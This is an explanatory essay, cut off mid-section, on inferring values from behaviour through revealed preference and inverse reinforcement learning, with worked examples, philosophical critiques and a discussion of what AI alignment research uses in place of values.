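# Inferring human values from choices: revealed preference, inverse reinforcement learning and the case for needs

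## What it means to read values from choices

Revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning are two methods for working out what people value from what they do. Economists began to develop revealed preference in the 1930s to study consumers. They infer which goods a person would rather have from what she buys at given prices. Computer scientists took up inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in the late 1990s. An IRL algorithm starts from a recording of someone's actions, such as a driver's steering and braking, and computes a goal that would explain them. Both methods can go wrong when something other than a person's values, such as a lack of money, explains what she did.

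### Two people who do not buy a medicine

Neither Nora nor Marta buys a certain medicine. Nora is well and doesn't need it. Marta has the illness it treats, but a bottle costs 40 and she has 30. The pharmacy's sales record is blank for both women, so working out what the medicine is worth to each of them requires facts from outside the record, such as her health, her money and the price.

Four words help to keep the cases apart. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another. Marta ranks having the medicine above keeping her money, and Nora does not. *Demand* is what a person would buy, or give something up for, given her means and the prices she faces. Neither woman has any demand for the medicine at 40, though Marta's would appear if the price fell to 25. *Use* is the actual consumption of a good or service, whatever brought it about, and neither of them uses the medicine.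 A *need* is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not she wants it or can pay for it. Marta has a need and Nora has none. (People also say that a driver needs petrol to reach the coast. That is an *instrumental need*, something required for a further end, which may be any end at all.)

Marta's case joins a preference to a need, but each of the four can also occur alone.

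| Person | Preference | Demand | Use | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, who is well | no | no | no | no |
| Marta, who is ill and has too little money | yes | no | no | yes |
| A man who has the illness without symptoms and would refuse a free bottle | no | no | no | yes |
| A healthy man who would like a bottle in the cupboard and cannot pay | yes | no | no | no |
| A healthy woman who renews an old order out of habit and never opens the bottles | no | yes | no | no |
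| A healthy patient who receives the medicine by mistake under anaesthetic | no | no | yes | no |

The economists' own definition of demand allows for the woman with the old order, though she may seem an unfair example because buying a thing seems to show that one wants it. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) define a demand function as a rule that picks one affordable bundle (a list of quantities of goods) for every combination of prices and wealth. The rule doesn't have to come from ranking anything. One of their consumers simply spends half her money on each of two goods. Someone who wanted to maximize the product of the two quantities would buy exactly the same bundles, so an observer can always fit a preference to this consumer's purchases, whether or not she has one.

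### From purchases to preferences

From the 1870s, economists built the theory of consumer choice on utility, meaning felt pleasure and pain. By the middle of the twentieth century, as Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization*, they had replaced it with only rankings of better and worse. The American economist Paul Samuelson objected in 1938 that this change did not go far enough. If people cannot learn how utility behaves by introspection, he argued, many will say they cannot learn the shape of a person's rankings that way either. He wanted a theory that started from market behaviour.

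If a person buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the one she bought. A *revealed preference* is a preference that an observer attributes to a person because of what she chose when other options were available. The options she could have taken are her *choice set*. Economists' version of this is the budget set, which contains the bundles she can afford at current prices.

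A purchase shows how the shopper ranks the chosen bundle only against others in her budget set. As Zheng (2020) explains in *Revealed Preference*, one observation does not settle how she ranks it against bundles that would have cost more than she spent. Marta had 30 in her purse and the bottle cost 40, so no bundle containing the medicine was in her budget set, and a careful economist would infer nothing about how much she wants it. The error arises when an analyst has the sales record but does not know how much money she had.

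Samuelson's *weak axiom of revealed preference* is a test of whether two purchases contradict each other. It requires that if a person buys A when she could have afforded B, she does not buy B on another occasion when she could have afforded A. Zheng gives figures for a shopper who fails this test with two goods, here called bread and milk. The table shows what each basket would have cost her on each day.

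| Prices | 10 bread and 1 milk | 5 bread and 4 milk |
|---|---|---|
| Bread 2, milk 2 | 22 (she buys this) | 18 |
| Bread 1, milk 2 | 12 | 13 (she buys this) |

On each day she passed over a basket that was cheaper than the one she bought. If she always prefers more of both goods, indifference between the baskets can't explain her choices, because she could have bought the cheaper one and added a little to it. Her first purchase therefore implies that she strictly prefers the bread-heavy basket, and her second implies that she strictly prefers the other one, so no single fixed ranking is consistent with both purchases.

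A failure of this kind doesn't necessarily mean the shopper is confused. She may have had guests on the second day. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a consumer who spends everything on whichever of two goods is more expensive. This consumer violates the axiom, but her behaviour could make sense if a high price signals quality or if she likes the prestige of buying expensive things. They point out that the whole model implicitly assumes that prices carry no information about quality and that neither prices nor wealth change what a person prefers. Patients who distrust a pill because it is cheap violate that assumption.

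The weak axiom compares bundles two at a time, so a shopper can pass it even if her choices form a circle of three, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Later economists added conditions that rule out longer circles. They also had to work with limited data, because nobody observes a person's purchases at all possible prices. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of prices and purchases free of such contradictions always fits some *utility function*, a rule that gives a higher number to a bundle the person prefers. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, set out the proof's consequences and state the guiding principle that observed choices give information about a consumer's underlying preferences. This departs from the original hope of doing without mental states, and economists and philosophers still dispute whether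 a revealed preference is something in the person's mind or a summary of her purchases.

### From actions to rewards

Much of what people do is more like driving than filling a basket, because each move changes the situation in which they make the next one. In their survey of the IRL literature, Arora and Doshi (2021) use the example of a driver approaching a difficult merge at a freeway entry ramp. An observer might learn from existing recordings of cars at such ramps how a typical driver trades safety against speed.

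In this case, a *situation* (technically, a "state") covers where the cars are and how fast they are moving. An *action* is something the driver can do in that situation, such as brake, hold her speed or accelerate. A *policy* is a rule saying how likely she is to take each action in each situation, for example that she brakes nine times in ten when another car is level with hers. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each situation or action a number, and the modeller assumes that the driver pursues a high total over the whole journey. It might give minus 1,000 for a collision and minus 1 for every second of delay. These figures are invented, but an observer would want to know their ratio because it determines how much delay she would accept to avoid a given risk of collision.

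In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from behaviour to reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The algorithm takes in the possible situations, the actions open to the person, how each action changes the situation, and a record of the situations she was in and what she did in each. It returns a reward function that would explain her behaviour, or a set of probabilities over several, since more than one will usually fit.

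The modeller also has to supply a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces her behaviour. This input is easy to overlook because it is not part of the recorded behaviour. The usual assumption, given in Parr's lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024), is that the person acts optimally or nearly so. In a post on the pitfalls of IRL, the machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans write more specifically that modellers usually add noise to the policy. On this assumption, called *noisy rationality*, a person takes better actions more often than worse ones but does not always take the best.

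A modeller can apply the same procedure to Nora and Marta. The situation is standing at the pharmacy counter, the possible actions are buying and leaving, and both women leave. If the modeller's description of the situation omits illness and money, the algorithm has no basis for giving the women different reward functions. Listing "buy" among Marta's actions is a further mistake, because she could not buy the medicine. Steinhardt and Evans warn that an observer who wrongly believes someone could have done something may infer that she places a high value on not doing it. An observer watching the recording may therefore infer that Marta wants to avoid medicine.

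### Why anyone wants more than the behaviour

Economists want to know people's preferences as well as their policy because they have to judge changes that have not happened yet, and the policy alone only lets an observer predict that people will go on as before. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a Tobin tax, a levy on financial transactions. Predicting how investors would respond to the tax requires knowing their preferences for trading, not just how they trade without it. Similarly, we cannot tell from Marta leaving the pharmacy when the bottle costs 40 what she would do if a clinic offered it free.

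IRL researchers infer reward functions for a similar reason. Steinhardt and Evans observe that it is hard to use the policies of human drivers in the 1930s to improve a self-driving car, because the task and the available actions have changed. The drivers' reward function might still apply even though their movements do not. Inferring rewards is also practical because people can often demonstrate what they cannot specify. Parr illustrates this by asking what one is optimising when one rides a bicycle.

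*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two uses for IRL in Ng and Russell's original paper: modeling how humans and animals learn, and giving an artificial agent a reward function it can act on. Russell later proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values in general, which is much harder than learning to park a car. Developers of language models already use a related approach. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how they infer rewards from people's demonstrations, choices and stated preferences, then use those rewards to train models. The survey acknowledges that such data are often noisy, partial or biased, but considers them among the most informative available.

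### What the two methods share, and where they part

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts* calls revealed preference theory "similar in spirit to IRL". Both assume that behaviour comes from pursuing something that stays the same while the observer collects data, and that the observer can infer it from the behaviour. For Osborne and Rubinstein's rational consumer, who picks the best bundle from any budget set, it is a fixed preference relation, and in IRL it is a reward function. Without the assumption of stability, purchases made on Monday and Friday would not be evidence about the same thing.

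Some researchers have begun to loosen this assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier IRL work allowing for human uncertainty and error still assumed that the person's policy was fixed over time. The paper studies someone who is still learning, so her behaviour changes as the observer watches, but it still aims to recover a reward function.

Revealed preference infers values from the bundles people choose within their budgets, so its data include prices and wealth. IRL infers them from sequences of actions, and its data include money only if the modeller adds it to the situation or the list of actions. But IRL can represent a goal that takes time to reach. A student who works every evening may dislike each evening and care only about the exam at the end, and a reward function can capture this by assigning the reward to the exam.

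Revealed preference and IRL also differ in how much they assume. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019), which uses the economists' tools to test whether a radar is optimising something, notes that revealed preference first tests whether any utility function fits the behaviour and only then estimates a set of them. IRL assumes that one fits and sets out to estimate it. Revealed preference also gives less information about utility. The utility numbers from Afriat's theorem only rank the options, so 10 against 5 means the same as 10 against 9, whereas the numbers in a reward function have to add up over time.

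These differences are partly due to habit, and the two literatures have begun to mix. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), for instance, extends Afriat's result to infer a utility function for an agent that faces several known budget constraints at once. Such a method could take Marta's 30 into account if somebody recorded it.

### Two questions about any such inference

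Suppose somebody did record it, but Marta now has 60, the medicine still costs 40, and a week's food costs 45. She buys the food. This time the medicine was in her choice set, so the economist can soundly infer that she ranks a full week's food above the medicine with 20 left over for food, but she still needs the medicine as much as she did before.

Or suppose a man has the illness but no symptoms. He has plenty of money and the pharmacy is next door, but he would not accept the medicine even as a gift. An observer who concludes that he does not want it is right, but the man will come to serious harm without it.

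Anyone who reads values from choices has to ask whether the inference correctly identifies what motivates the person, and whether what motivates them is what is valuable for them, for instance because it serves their *wellbeing*, how well their life goes for them. An analyst who concludes that the original Marta has no interest in medicine is wrong about what motivates her, and could correct the mistake by finding out her income and the price. The case of the man without symptoms raises only the second question. More records of his shopping would not help to answer it, because until he falls ill he would make the same choices even if the medicine did nothing for him.

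## Decide what a choice is evidence of

Suppose again that Marta has 60, the medicine costs 40 and a week's food costs 45. She buys the food, and an economist says she prefers food to medicine. The economist could mean four things. The statement could summarise her behaviour, to help a shopkeeper predict what she will buy next week. It could describe a ranking in her mind. It could be a judgement that she is better off with the food. Or it could be the basis for a claim about what other people owe her, for instance that a charity with one parcel for Marta ought to fill it with food.

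Her purchase is much stronger evidence for the shopkeeper's prediction than for the claim on the charity, because the other readings depend on facts that a sales record doesn't include.

| What the attributed preference stands for | What the observer has to know besides the purchase |
|---|---|
| A summary that predicts choices | Whether she will face similar options in similar circumstances |
| A ranking in her mind | What she believed about the food and the medicine |
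| Her wellbeing | Also whether she was buying for her own good and could judge it |
| A claim on others | Also what other people owe her, and what they owe to everyone else |

If Marta bought the food for her brother, the shopkeeper can predict her purchases just as well, but nobody can conclude from them that she is better off.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticized his fellow economists for conflating such readings. He complained that they give a person a single preference ordering and treat it as a record of his interests, a measure of his welfare, a statement of what he thinks ought to be done and a description of what he actually chooses. Sen wrote that a person who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reprints this passage, the best known in the essay.

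### A summary of what people choose

The most modest reading treats a preference as shorthand for a pattern in someone's choices. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this *behaviourism*. The rival view, *mentalism*, holds that preferences are states of mind as real as electrons, even though we cannot observe them directly. Dietrich and List write that behaviourism is still the dominant view in economics, though it fell out of favour long ago in psychology and linguistics.

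*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that, on the behaviourist view, choices come first and the preference ordering is only a formal description of them.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend this way of working in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that economic models make predictions only about choices, so evidence about brains or feelings can neither support nor refute them. This answers the complaint that economists have a crude theory of the mind, because on this view their models don't contain one. Such a model is enough for a shopkeeper deciding how much bread to order, who only needs to predict what customers will buy.

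Sen thought revealed preference left economists with a "remarkably mute theory", which explains behaviour by preferences that are themselves defined by behaviour. He granted that the theory has some content, because it requires choices to be consistent and observation could show that they are not. But consistency is hard to test. People like variety, so a shopper who buys fish on Monday and lentils on Tuesday has not contradicted herself. The tester therefore has to look at sequences of choices, and the shopper's tastes may change over a long sequence. Sen guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but not yet falsified, and some who thought it patently false.

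In *A Unificationist Defence of Revealed Preferences* (2020), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh replies to the charge of circularity. She argues that a theory can explain many separate facts by bringing them under a few patterns, without naming a cause. If one preference ordering fits everything Marta bought in a year of changing prices, we have learned something about her purchases, even if the ordering only summarizes them. This is a fair answer as long as the pattern holds, but it does not help us judge whether the pattern will survive a change in Marta's life, because that depends on why she bought the food.

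Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, later argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He gave the example of a dinner guest who takes nothing when the fruit basket holds one apple but takes an apple when it holds two.

This formally violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. The options are taking nothing (*x*), taking a particular apple (*y*) and taking the other apple (*z*). The guest picks *x* when only *x* and *y* are available, but picks *y* when *z* is available too, so she has chosen each of *x* and *y* over the other while both were available. She is being polite and doesn't want to take the last apple. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake makes the same kind of reversal when the host adds a slice larger than the rest.

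Defenders of the standard theory answer that the options were misdescribed. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, they say, so the guest never reverses a ranking. This removes the contradiction, but to describe the options that way, the analyst must already know about the guest's manners, which was Sen's point. Redescription must also have a limit. If the analyst can split options as finely as she likes, she can make any pair of choices consistent, and no choices could violate the axiom. To decide which differences count, she needs a view about what the guest could reasonably care about. An IRL modeller makes the same decision when she chooses which facts to include in the description of a situation.

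### A ranking in the person's mind

Most people who ask what Marta prefers want to know something about her beyond the pattern in her purchases. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2000) argues in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that choices alone cannot provide this, because they depend on a person's beliefs as well as her preferences.

An investor buys stock A instead of stock B because she wants the larger return and expects A to pay more. If she had expected B to pay more, the same preference would have led her to buy B. With suitable beliefs, any set of choices is compatible with any set of preferences. In a later book, Hausman gives the example of Romeo, who would much rather live with Juliet but kills himself because he falsely believes she is dead.

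The difficulty is most obvious in game theory, where the outcome of a person's action depends on what others do. A driver who brakes at a freeway merge may prefer to go first but expect the other car not to give way. An observer who ignores that expectation will conclude that she prefers to wait. Hausman would abandon the notion of revealed preference altogether. He thinks economists were right to want testable theories but wrong to infer that they must avoid mentioning mental states they can't observe.

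An observer can sometimes use bets to work out the beliefs from behaviour too. If a woman would rather win a prize when stock A does better than win the same prize when stock B does better, she presumably thinks A is more likely to do better. But this works only if she wants the prize and doesn't care which stock wins it for her. The observer has therefore replaced an assumption about her beliefs with assumptions about her preferences, though these may be harmless when the prize is cash.

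The philosopher Johanna Thoma's *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) concedes to Hausman that the modeller has to describe the options with some reference to the chooser's mind, but maintains that the preference itself can still be a matter of behaviour. On such a description, Romeo chooses between dying and living without Juliet, and his action reveals how he ranks the two. Thoma's defence answers the charge that the project is incoherent, and it can also deal with the polite guest, who sees the apple as the last one. But anyone inferring Romeo's preferences still has to find out what he believed, and can't do so from his actions alone. For their purposes, this is most of what Hausman was asking for.

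Beck (2024) rejects the revival in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, using both the argument from belief and an argument from causality. If a preference is only a pattern in what Marta buys, it can't have caused her to buy the food. Vredenburgh answers that explanations need not be causal. That may satisfy someone who wants to organise a year of sales data, but it is less help to a doctor who wants to know whether talking to Marta about her illness would change what she buys, because that is a question about causes.

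### The person's wellbeing

Even a correct account of what Marta ranks highest may be a poor guide to what is good for her. Sen explained how economists came to overlook this difference. They infer a person's utility from her choices, so if her choices are consistent, she "can hardly escape maximizing" her own utility. The egoist, the altruist and the class-conscious militant therefore all seem to be serving themselves. The philosopher and bishop Joseph Butler argued against this kind of reasoning in his sermons of 1726.

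Sen had set out his objection a few years earlier, in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). By his own later summary, he argued there that the approach presumes both too little and too much. It presumes too little because choices are not the only source of information about preferences and welfare. A researcher could, for example, ask Marta why she left the medicine on the shelf. It presumes too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and the chooser's own welfare is only one of them.

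Sen's main example of such a consideration is *commitment*, which he distinguished from *sympathy*. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a commentary on his work, quotes the distinction. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy. If you feel no worse off but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment.

Two women might each give 100 to a campaign against torture, one from sympathy and one from commitment. The sympathetic donor may feel some relief if the campaign succeeds, while the committed donor expects nothing for herself and is 100 poorer. Their bank statements show the same donation, so an analyst who infers wellbeing from donations would credit both with the same gain. The dinner guest is a smaller example of this problem, because she may go home still wanting the apple she left.

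Gul and Pesendorfer define welfare in terms of choice. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, quotes their criterion, on which one policy is better for a person than another exactly when she would choose it if she could. Because this is a definition, cases of commitment cannot refute it. But a government that asks which policy is better for people usually wants to know how their lives will go. If that differs from welfare in the defined sense, the government has no obvious reason to care about the latter.

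Hausman denies that satisfying preferences amounts to wellbeing, even if the preferences are informed and rational. He allows that preferences can be evidence of wellbeing, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. They are good evidence when people are looking after their own interests, know the relevant facts and are competent to judge what will benefit them. Marta may have met these conditions when she made her purchase, but the man who felt healthy and refused the free bottle didn't, because he didn't know what the illness would do to him.

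A rival tradition holds that wellbeing consists in having one's informed preferences satisfied. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends this view and contrasts it with the evidential account. Supporters of either could say that the man would benefit from the medicine if he would want it once he understood his illness. The two accounts differ over a well-informed woman who gives her savings to a distant cause and never hears what became of it. If satisfying informed preferences constitutes welfare, the cause's success makes her better off, unless the theory counts only preferences about her own life. On Hausman's account, her gift was not self-interested, so it is not evidence of how well off she is. People judging ordinary purchases will rarely have to settle this dispute, because on either theory they need to find out what the shopper knew.

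In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to keep choice as the guide to welfare while discarding misleading choices. In their method, the analyst records the options and any features of the situation that might sway a person, such as the order in which the options appear. She then removes any choice if independent evidence suggests that the person misunderstood what was on offer. In one of their examples, an American visitor to Britain looks left and steps off the kerb into traffic from the right, which is not evidence that the visitor wanted to be run over. Among the remaining choices, option A counts as better than option B if the person never picks B when both are available.

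Suppose Marta buys the food whenever the medicine is behind the pharmacist's counter, and the medicine whenever it is on an open shelf. If neither set of purchases was a mistake, the method ranks neither option above the other. If it turns out that she hadn't noticed the medicine behind the counter, the analyst discards the food purchases and concludes that she is better off with the medicine.

This largely answers objections about ignorance and error, though it can leave many options unranked. It doesn't address commitment. The donor against torture understood what she was doing, so her gift stays in the data and counts as evidence that giving made her better off. The analyst also needs evidence from outside the choices to decide which ones to discard, which is why Sen said the approach presumed too little.

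### A claim on others

Even if food really is best for Marta, it doesn't follow that the charity owes her food, or that she should get it before somebody hungrier. The designers of an AI system that acts for people face a similar gap between what a person wants and what the system ought to do. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), by a philosopher then at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six things such a system could follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, her revealed preferences, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her wellbeing, and values in the sense of what morally ought to be done.

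He sees advantages in revealed preferences. A system could watch people, work out what they are trying to achieve and help them achieve it. It could respond in real time, without waiting for instructions, and would use available data. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and choosing among them may require contested assumptions about how rational people are. Behaviour also gives reliable information only about choices that people actually face. Emergencies are rare, so a system would have little data about what people want in them, even though mistakes could matter most there.

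Gabriel's deeper objection is that it is unclear why revealed preferences should have any authority over what an AI system does. People sometimes prefer things that harm them because they don't know the consequences, are addicted, heavily discount the future or want to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about how others live, including their sexuality, and some of these preferences are malicious. A system that simply counted such preferences could restrict those other people's lives. People who have had little may also have learned to want less, so their choices can reflect the injustice they have lived with.

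These three problems affect different readings of a choice. The addict's behaviour may predict her next purchase very well and still be bad evidence of her wellbeing. A man who wants his neighbour to fail may be well informed, and might even enjoy the failure, but his wish gives nobody a reason to help him. Bernheim and Rangel's method would not solve this problem, because the method screens out mistakes and he has not made one.

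Gabriel then considers whether the other targets would do better. Using informed preferences removes errors of fact and reasoning, but someone has to correct the observed preferences, so the approach no longer relies on observation alone. Informed preferences can also be harmful because, as Hume held, a person can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any end, including harm to herself or others.

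Gabriel thinks wellbeing is a better target. People disagree about what it is, but less than they disagree about which ends are rational, and most accounts include health, security, nutrition, shelter and relationships. A system that aimed at these would not help anyone to harm herself. It would still need some account of whose interests count and how to trade them off. An act can also serve someone's interests and still be wrong. I might gain from stealing, and a society might gain from blaming an innocent person to prevent a riot. Gabriel therefore favours aligning AI with moral principles, and since people disagree about morality, he looks for fair ways to choose the principles.

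His argument is against treating revealed preferences as the final authority, but they remain useful evidence. A system required to promote someone's wellbeing within the limits of other people's rights would still have to find out what she likes. How much the distinction matters depends on what the system does. Inferring preferences from behaviour is much less risky in software that picks the next song than in software that allocates hospital beds.

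### What alignment papers put in place of values

Six years later, in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked at how researchers had handled these distinctions. They chose four papers, each with more than 1,000 citations, that they judged to have defined the field. They searched for work on value alignment that cited any of the four between 2016 and 2024 and found 576 papers. They discarded those that mentioned the topic only in passing and kept 94. Two co-authors read each paper and answered a list of questions about it, choosing one of two answers or "not applicable" for each question.

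They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% relied on utility maximization, openly or implicitly. Only 9% treated principles as the basis of values.

Some of these results are firmer than others, because the readers often disagreed. The table gives the share of papers on which two readers gave the same answer, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0 means the readers agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed.

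| Question about each paper | Result | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it define or describe value? | 79% do not | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Are values revealed preferences or principles? | 82% preferences | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Does it use utility maximization? | 87% do | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Does it describe values in their social setting ("thick") or only as something to calculate with ("thin")? | 66% thin | 52.8% | 0.24 |
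| Are values static or can they change? | 53% static | 51.0% | 0.13 |

Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen rows of their table average about 70%. They discussed many of the disagreements but did not resolve all of them. Kappa can be low even when readers mostly agree, if nearly every paper gets the same answer, so the finding that preferences stand in for values looks fairly solid. The figure for undefined values is less reliable. On whether the field treats values as static, the two readers agreed on only half the papers, which is too few to settle the question.

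The audit's figures on human raters, the people whose judgements many of these papers use as data, are also inconsistent. The audit reports that 29 of the 94 papers stated how many raters took part, but also that 77% of the papers with human raters left the number out. Even if all 94 had used human raters, the second figure would mean that only about 22 gave the number. The readers agreed on this question barely more often than chance would predict.

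The audit can show only a limited amount about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because none of its four starting papers is about IRL. All four concern learning from human feedback, three of them in language models. In the usual form of learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict which output they would favour, and developers train the system to score highly on those predictions. Smart and colleagues say the 87% is unsurprising because maximizing a score is part of the technique. Papers that cite work on human feedback were also likely to use preferences as data. The audit therefore describes one influential body of research up to 2024, and a sample that started from Ng and Russell's paper on IRL might look quite different.

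Smart and colleagues trace the use of preferences in training language models to revealed preference theory. The two are similar, but Marta buys food that she will eat, while a rater typically reads two answers to a prompt and marks the one that better meets criteria set by the researchers, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The rater's choice may be good evidence of how she applies those criteria, and may help predict how she would judge the next pair. It is hardly evidence of her own wellbeing, and she might privately have liked the other answer more.

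OpenAI acknowledged this in its 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, one of the audit's four starting papers. In a passage the audit quotes, the company says the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly its own raters and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". Other papers in the sample use a second language model instead of raters to compare the answers. No person made the comparisons in those datasets, so anyone who wants to learn about human preferences from them first has to show that the second model judges as people would.

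## Infer a reward from behaviour, and see what the data leave open

Suppose a welfare scheme sends Marta a weekly voucher that she can exchange for a week's supply of her medicine or a coach trip to the sea. Over 100 weeks, she chooses the medicine 95 times and the trip 5 times. An analyst wants to know how much more she values the medicine than the trip.

### From a record of choices to a reward

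The analyst begins by listing the situations and the actions open to Marta in each. Here there is one situation, holding a voucher, and two actions. Next she needs a behavioural model. If she assumed that Marta always takes the better option, she would have to conclude that the two are worth exactly the same, because Marta has taken both. Most modellers therefore assume noisy rationality. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the usual formula:

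P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

P(a | s) is the probability that a person in situation s takes action a. Q(s, a) is the value to her of taking that action, meaning the immediate reward plus the reward she can expect afterwards. Each voucher is a separate choice, so Q here is the reward from the medicine or the trip. β sets how reliably she takes the better action. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she takes the best action nearly every time. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, the analyst calculates exp(β Q) for each action and divides each result by the sum of them all.

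With two actions, the odds of medicine over trip are exp(β × gap), where the gap is the medicine's value minus the trip's. Marta's odds are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, so the best-fitting gap is ln(19)/β, which is about 2.94 if β is 1.

The analyst may prefer to assign probabilities to several candidate rewards rather than pick a single best fit. She first works out the *likelihood* of the record under each candidate, which is how probable those 100 choices would be if the candidate were true. If a candidate implies that Marta takes the medicine with probability p each week, the likelihood is p⁹⁵ × (1 − p)⁵. The analyst then multiplies each likelihood by the probability she gave that candidate beforehand, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows the results for three gaps that she considered equally probable at the start.

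| Gap in value | Predicted share of medicine if β = 1 | Probability after the record if β = 1 | Predicted share of medicine if β = 0.5 | Probability after the record if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | under 0.1% | 62% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.7% | 82% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.3% | 92% | 99.9% |

If the analyst sets β to 1, she ends up almost certain that the gap is 3, but if she sets it to 0.5, the same choices by Marta make her almost certain that it is 5. Halving β doubles the best-fitting gap, from 2.94 to 5.89. Data from another thousand vouchers would not show which gap is right, because the choices determine only the product of β and the gap.

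When one action affects the next, as on the freeway ramp, the steps are the same but take far more computing. For every candidate reward, the computer has to work out how the driver would act from each situation onwards, because Q depends on her later actions. It then multiplies together the probabilities of all her recorded actions.

### How noisy is the person?

If Marta's β is the same for every choice, a wrong figure for it scales all the inferred reward gaps by the same factor. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats this kind of ambiguity as harmless, because rescaling a reward function leaves the ranking of options unchanged. But it matters for comparisons between people. Suppose Pavel also takes the medicine 95 times in 100, but he ticks the form in a hurry and his β is half of Marta's. The formula then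 gives him twice her gap. People running a scheme with one spare dose could not tell from the two records who cares more about getting it.

One way to estimate β is to give people a task whose reward the analyst already knows, such as a game with a fixed score, and see how often they miss the best move. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) tried this with simulated people in small grid worlds, using four known reward functions and five pieces of feedback on each. When the simulated people were very error-prone, the fitted β led to much better inferences than the common default of 1. Fitting β also helped when the errors were systematic, such as considering only the near future.

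They also found that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose Marta's true gap is 3 and one week she takes the trip. The chance of that is about 1 in 20 at β = 1, but about 1 in 8,000 at β = 3. An analyst who wrongly assumes β = 3 will treat a single trip as strong evidence against the correct gap. Ghosal and colleagues chose their calibration method for simplicity, and it assumes that people are as careful in the game as in the choices the analyst cares about.

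Economists derive the same formula without assuming that people make mistakes. In *dynamic discrete choice* (DDC), a branch of econometrics that infers rewards from choices made over time, the person always takes the best option, but part of her reward is hidden from the observer and varies between occasions. For example, Marta's sister may have been on the coach in one of the five trip weeks. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that if the hidden part follows a type 1 extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of noisy rationality. A large hidden part corresponds to a small β.

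So the record cannot show whether the five trips were lapses or good decisions made for reasons the analyst didn't see. The distinction matters a great deal for an assistant deciding whether to override Marta when she asks for the coach, though it makes no difference to a forecast of how many trips she will take next year.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

A reward function is *identifiable* if enough data of the available kind would single it out. Ng and Russell found an extreme failure of identifiability in their 2000 paper, which assumed optimal behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, no action is better than any other, so any behaviour is optimal. To avoid such degenerate solutions, they proposed choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Later researchers objected that real demonstrations are noisy and do not clearly beat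 every alternative. Assuming noisy rationality is a simpler way to deal with the zero reward, because someone who got nothing from either option would then take the medicine about 50 times in 100.

Other ambiguities remain because the formula uses only differences in value between actions in the same situation. If the gap is 3, the medicine could be worth 3 to Marta and the trip 0, or the medicine could be worth 0 and a week without it −3. The second description sounds more like a need, but both fit her voucher choices equally well.

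By the DDC survey's way of counting unknowns, a reward function for 10 situations with 3 actions in each contains 30 numbers. A policy contains only 20 independent ones, because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. Even an analyst who knew β and how every action changes the situation would have to get the other 10 numbers from somewhere else.

Because these numbers are missing, an observer can move reward from one moment to another. For any function h that gives each situation a number, the observer can add to the reward for each action the h of the situation it leads to, and subtract the h of the situation it starts from. Over a whole journey these changes cancel except at the two ends, so the person's behaviour does not change. If she discounts later rewards, h for the next situation has to be discounted too, and if the outcome is uncertain, it has to be averaged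 over the possible next situations. AI researchers call this *potential-based reward shaping*.

For example, a student can work for two evenings and then sit an exam, or give up at any point. The two reward functions below differ by such a shift.

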